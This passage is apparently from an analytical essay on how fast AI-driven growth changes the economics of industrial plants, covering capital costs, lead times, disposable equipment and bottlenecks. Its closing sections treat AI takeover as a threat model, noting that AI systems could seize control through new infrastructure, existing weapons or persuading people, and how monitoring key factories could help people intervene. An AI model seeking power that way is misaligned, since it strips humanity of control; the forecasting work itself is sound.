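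Still, modest differences in growth rate compound. Suppose factories take eight months to build in one country and two years in another, roughly as Denain and Rivière estimate for China and the West. With a = 0.7 in both countries, the first country's industry would grow about 18-fold in five years and the second's about 9-fold. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world this way.

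### The price of waiting

Fast economic growth would affect a company's choice of plant by raising the cost of capital. If the economy grows at rate g, money tied up in an unfinished plant could have grown at about that rate elsewhere, so money spent t years before start-up costs e^(gt) times its face value. At g = 0.5 per year, money spent 2.5 years before start-up costs about 3.5 times its face value, compared with about 1.13 times at an interest rate of 5 percent.

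Under the 0.6 rule, a plant ten times as large as a small unit has a lower capital cost per unit of capacity. At 5 percent interest, that advantage would disappear if the large plant's capital were tied up 18 years longer than the small unit's before production began. At g = 0.5, about 22 months longer would be enough.

Waiting can also cost more than cheap design saves, so fast growth favors whichever plant starts producing soonest, even if engineering is free. In the earlier example of ten plants, cheap design saved a custom builder $90 million per plant. If the custom plant took a year longer to build than the standard one, its capital would be tied up for six more months on average before the plant started producing. At g = 0.5, this delay adds about 28 percent, or at least $280 million, to the cost of a $1,000 million plant.

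Small units usually start sooner, but a small custom machine that needs a special forging may take longer than a large solar farm. A builder in a fast-growing economy should compare lead times directly instead of judging by size.

Small machines may also have an advantage once they are running. An engineer who read *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that most industrial processes run about five times as fast if everything is five times smaller in each dimension. Each product then has 1/125 of the mass, but so does the machine, so each kilogram of machinery produces five times as much material in the same time. The engineer roughly estimated that an economy of such machines would double in about five weeks. Ovens and electric motors don't follow this rule, and nobody has built such an economy, so the figure is mostly a curiosity. Still, faster growth could favor small equipment for physical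 reasons as well as financial ones.

### Cheap equipment that wears out quickly

Durability is also worth less when growth is fast. If the economy doubles every year, it grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine. Binder points out that the machine is then a negligible part of industry for almost all of its useful life, and concludes that builders should choose cheaper, less durable equipment. Forethought summarizes the idea as "cheap, disposable, infrastructure".

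The value today of a machine that produces steadily for T years is proportional to

(1 − e^(−rT)) ÷ r

where r is the return that money can earn elsewhere. The table compares short-lived machines with one that produces the same amount each year for 30 years.

| Service life | Value at r = 0.05 | Value at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12% | 63% |
| 5 years | 28% | 92% |
| 10 years | 51% | 99% |

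At an interest rate of 5 percent, a machine that lasts five years is worth buying only if it costs over 72 percent less than the durable one. In the fast-growing economy, it only has to cost 8 percent less.

Binder estimates how far each kind of equipment could go in this direction. The savings are limited because a foundation must still carry its load, and a power line its current, even if the owner needs them only briefly. Using all the available savings would raise the growth rate from about 0.68 to a little under 0.85, with about half of the gain coming from buildings. He isn't sure companies could achieve this, because the limits for each kind of equipment come from an AI model's engineering judgment, not measurements.

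Cheap engineering would help here because most existing designs are meant for a long service life, and redesigning pumps, buildings and panels to last five years would take an enormous amount of work. Each new design would also need checking and approval, so this use of cheap engineering favors standard products.

Old plants could be useful models too. In 1947, American industry used more labor and less capital for the same output than it does now. A steel mill designed like those of 1947 might suit an economy with abundant robots, although engineers would have to adapt it to modern materials and safety rules. Binder calculates that, if labor were free, the maximum growth rate with current American production methods would be less than half the rate with 1947 methods.

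### Large plants ordered by the hundred

Fast growth also removes some of the usual objections to large plants. A region that uses 10 gigawatts of power and grows by 2 percent a year needs about five years to absorb a one-gigawatt plant. At g = 0.5 it needs about ten weeks, so the plant would be underused only briefly.

Large plants could also become standard products instead of custom-engineered ones, simply because owners would order so many. Suppose owners order ten refineries in the first year and double their orders each year after that. After five years they will have ordered 310. At a learning rate of 5 percent, the last one would cost about 35 percent less than the first.

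But if each refinery took five years to complete, owners would place all 310 orders before they had any operating experience, and every plant could share a hidden fault, as France's reactors did. Makers of units with three-month lead times could find and fix such faults between orders.

The case for large standard plants therefore depends on building them faster. Devanney proposes to do this by assembling large reactors in shipyards. If this worked, a fast-growing industry could have economies of scale without years of waiting.

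### One slow input

Units that can be built quickly don't help much if they depend on something that takes years to expand. A reader of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip factories would be the bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the physical capital an AI-directed economy needs, and that a larger chip industry can make up for a longer lead time.

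The growth equation supports Binder if only a small share of capital has a long lead time. Suppose 1 percent of capital has a lead time of three years and the rest has one of three months. With a = 0.7, the doubling time rises only from 1.15 to 1.19 years. If 20 percent of capital has the three-year lead time, the doubling time rises to 1.6 years.

This assumes that the slow industry is already large enough. The reader also worried about reaching that size, because even a massive increase in spending may not quickly expand a very complex industry. The reducer shortage that Denain and Rivière describe is a simpler example of the same problem. Binder's delays also leave out time spent in order queues. A power transformer, for instance, takes about three months to make, but buyers may wait years for one. Binder also assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays, which seems unlikely for reactors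 and large chemical plants.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue more generally that "weak links" in production restrain growth even as machines improve rapidly, though they call their numbers very preliminary. Binder answers that a few tasks that only people can do would not limit growth tightly. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other tasks could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This is a good answer where workers can change jobs, but it doesn't help when the weak link is a catalyst test that takes two years.

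### Hurried construction and finished designs

Building factories faster costs more. Davidson and Hadshar note that doubling the number of robots every five months would mean building factories in weeks, which they expect would add a very large cost. They think the extra cost would be small if doubling took two years.

Owners would accept some of that penalty. Cutting construction from two years to one shortens the average wait by six months. At g = 0.5, an owner would pay up to 28 percent more for this, compared with about 2.5 percent at today's interest rate. Small units could save time more cheaply, because crews can work on many of them at once without getting in each other's way.

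Faster design adds much less to growth than faster construction, because design ties up no steel or concrete. Suppose a plant costs $1,000 million to build, and construction takes five years after two years of design. Design labor has already become 90 percent cheaper, so the design costs $10 million. At g = 0.5, waiting raises the cost of construction to about $3,490 million and the cost of design to about $200 million. If AI also completes the design 90 percent faster, the design cost falls to about $130 million, which reduces the total by only 2 percent.

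An owner can also prepare designs before construction money is available. This is easiest with a standard design, since a custom one needs a known site and customer. Fast custom design could still be valuable in an economy that doubles every year or two, because a plant designed two years in advance may no longer fit its suppliers or its market.

Better design can speed up growth more if it prevents delays after construction starts. In the model by Forsyth and colleagues, rework explains about eight months of the median American reactor's delay. At g = 0.5, eight extra months of construction adds about 18 percent to the plant's cost. A six-month wait for permission to operate a finished plant adds 28 percent, because the owner has already paid for everything. Regulators could approve designs before construction begins, but they would still have to inspect the finished plant.

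### Construction time and an AI takeover

Davidson and Hadshar study industrial growth partly because it affects how soon AI systems could seize control from humanity. They observe that many ways of seizing control depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. All else equal, faster industrial growth would therefore make a takeover possible sooner.

An industry trying to grow quickly would choose units that are quicker to build wherever it could, so the years it takes to build a typical large plant, such as a reactor or refinery, are poor evidence that construction would cause a long delay. With a = 0.7, growing a hundredfold takes about 7.6 years with three-month lead times and 14.5 years with plants that take five years to build. Better technology could shorten both periods considerably.

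Even the fast forecasts include some delay. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double for the first time, and Denain and Rivière expect the building of new factories to delay the first wave of robots. Cheap design labor alone would probably shorten these delays only a little. It would matter more if it were used to redesign equipment that is quick to build, so forecasts of a takeover's timing should treat design and construction separately.

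Slow construction would not rule out a takeover. A takeover may need little new industry, for instance if AI systems gained control of existing weapons or persuaded people to act for them. Companies and governments may also build the robot industry themselves. Binder thinks this would be hard to stop, because any country that refused would fall behind the others. The construction period would then protect people only if they used it to find out whether the AI systems were safe.

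Fast growth alone doesn't make an AI takeover likely. A takeover would also require AI systems that try to seize power and people who fail to stop them, and input-output tables contain no evidence about either.

The choice of plant could affect how easily people can intervene. Thousands of small standard units, spread over many sites under a single approval, would be harder to watch than a few large custom plants. But the small units might all depend on a few factories for a part such as reducers, and governments could monitor those factories more easily than every place where robots work.
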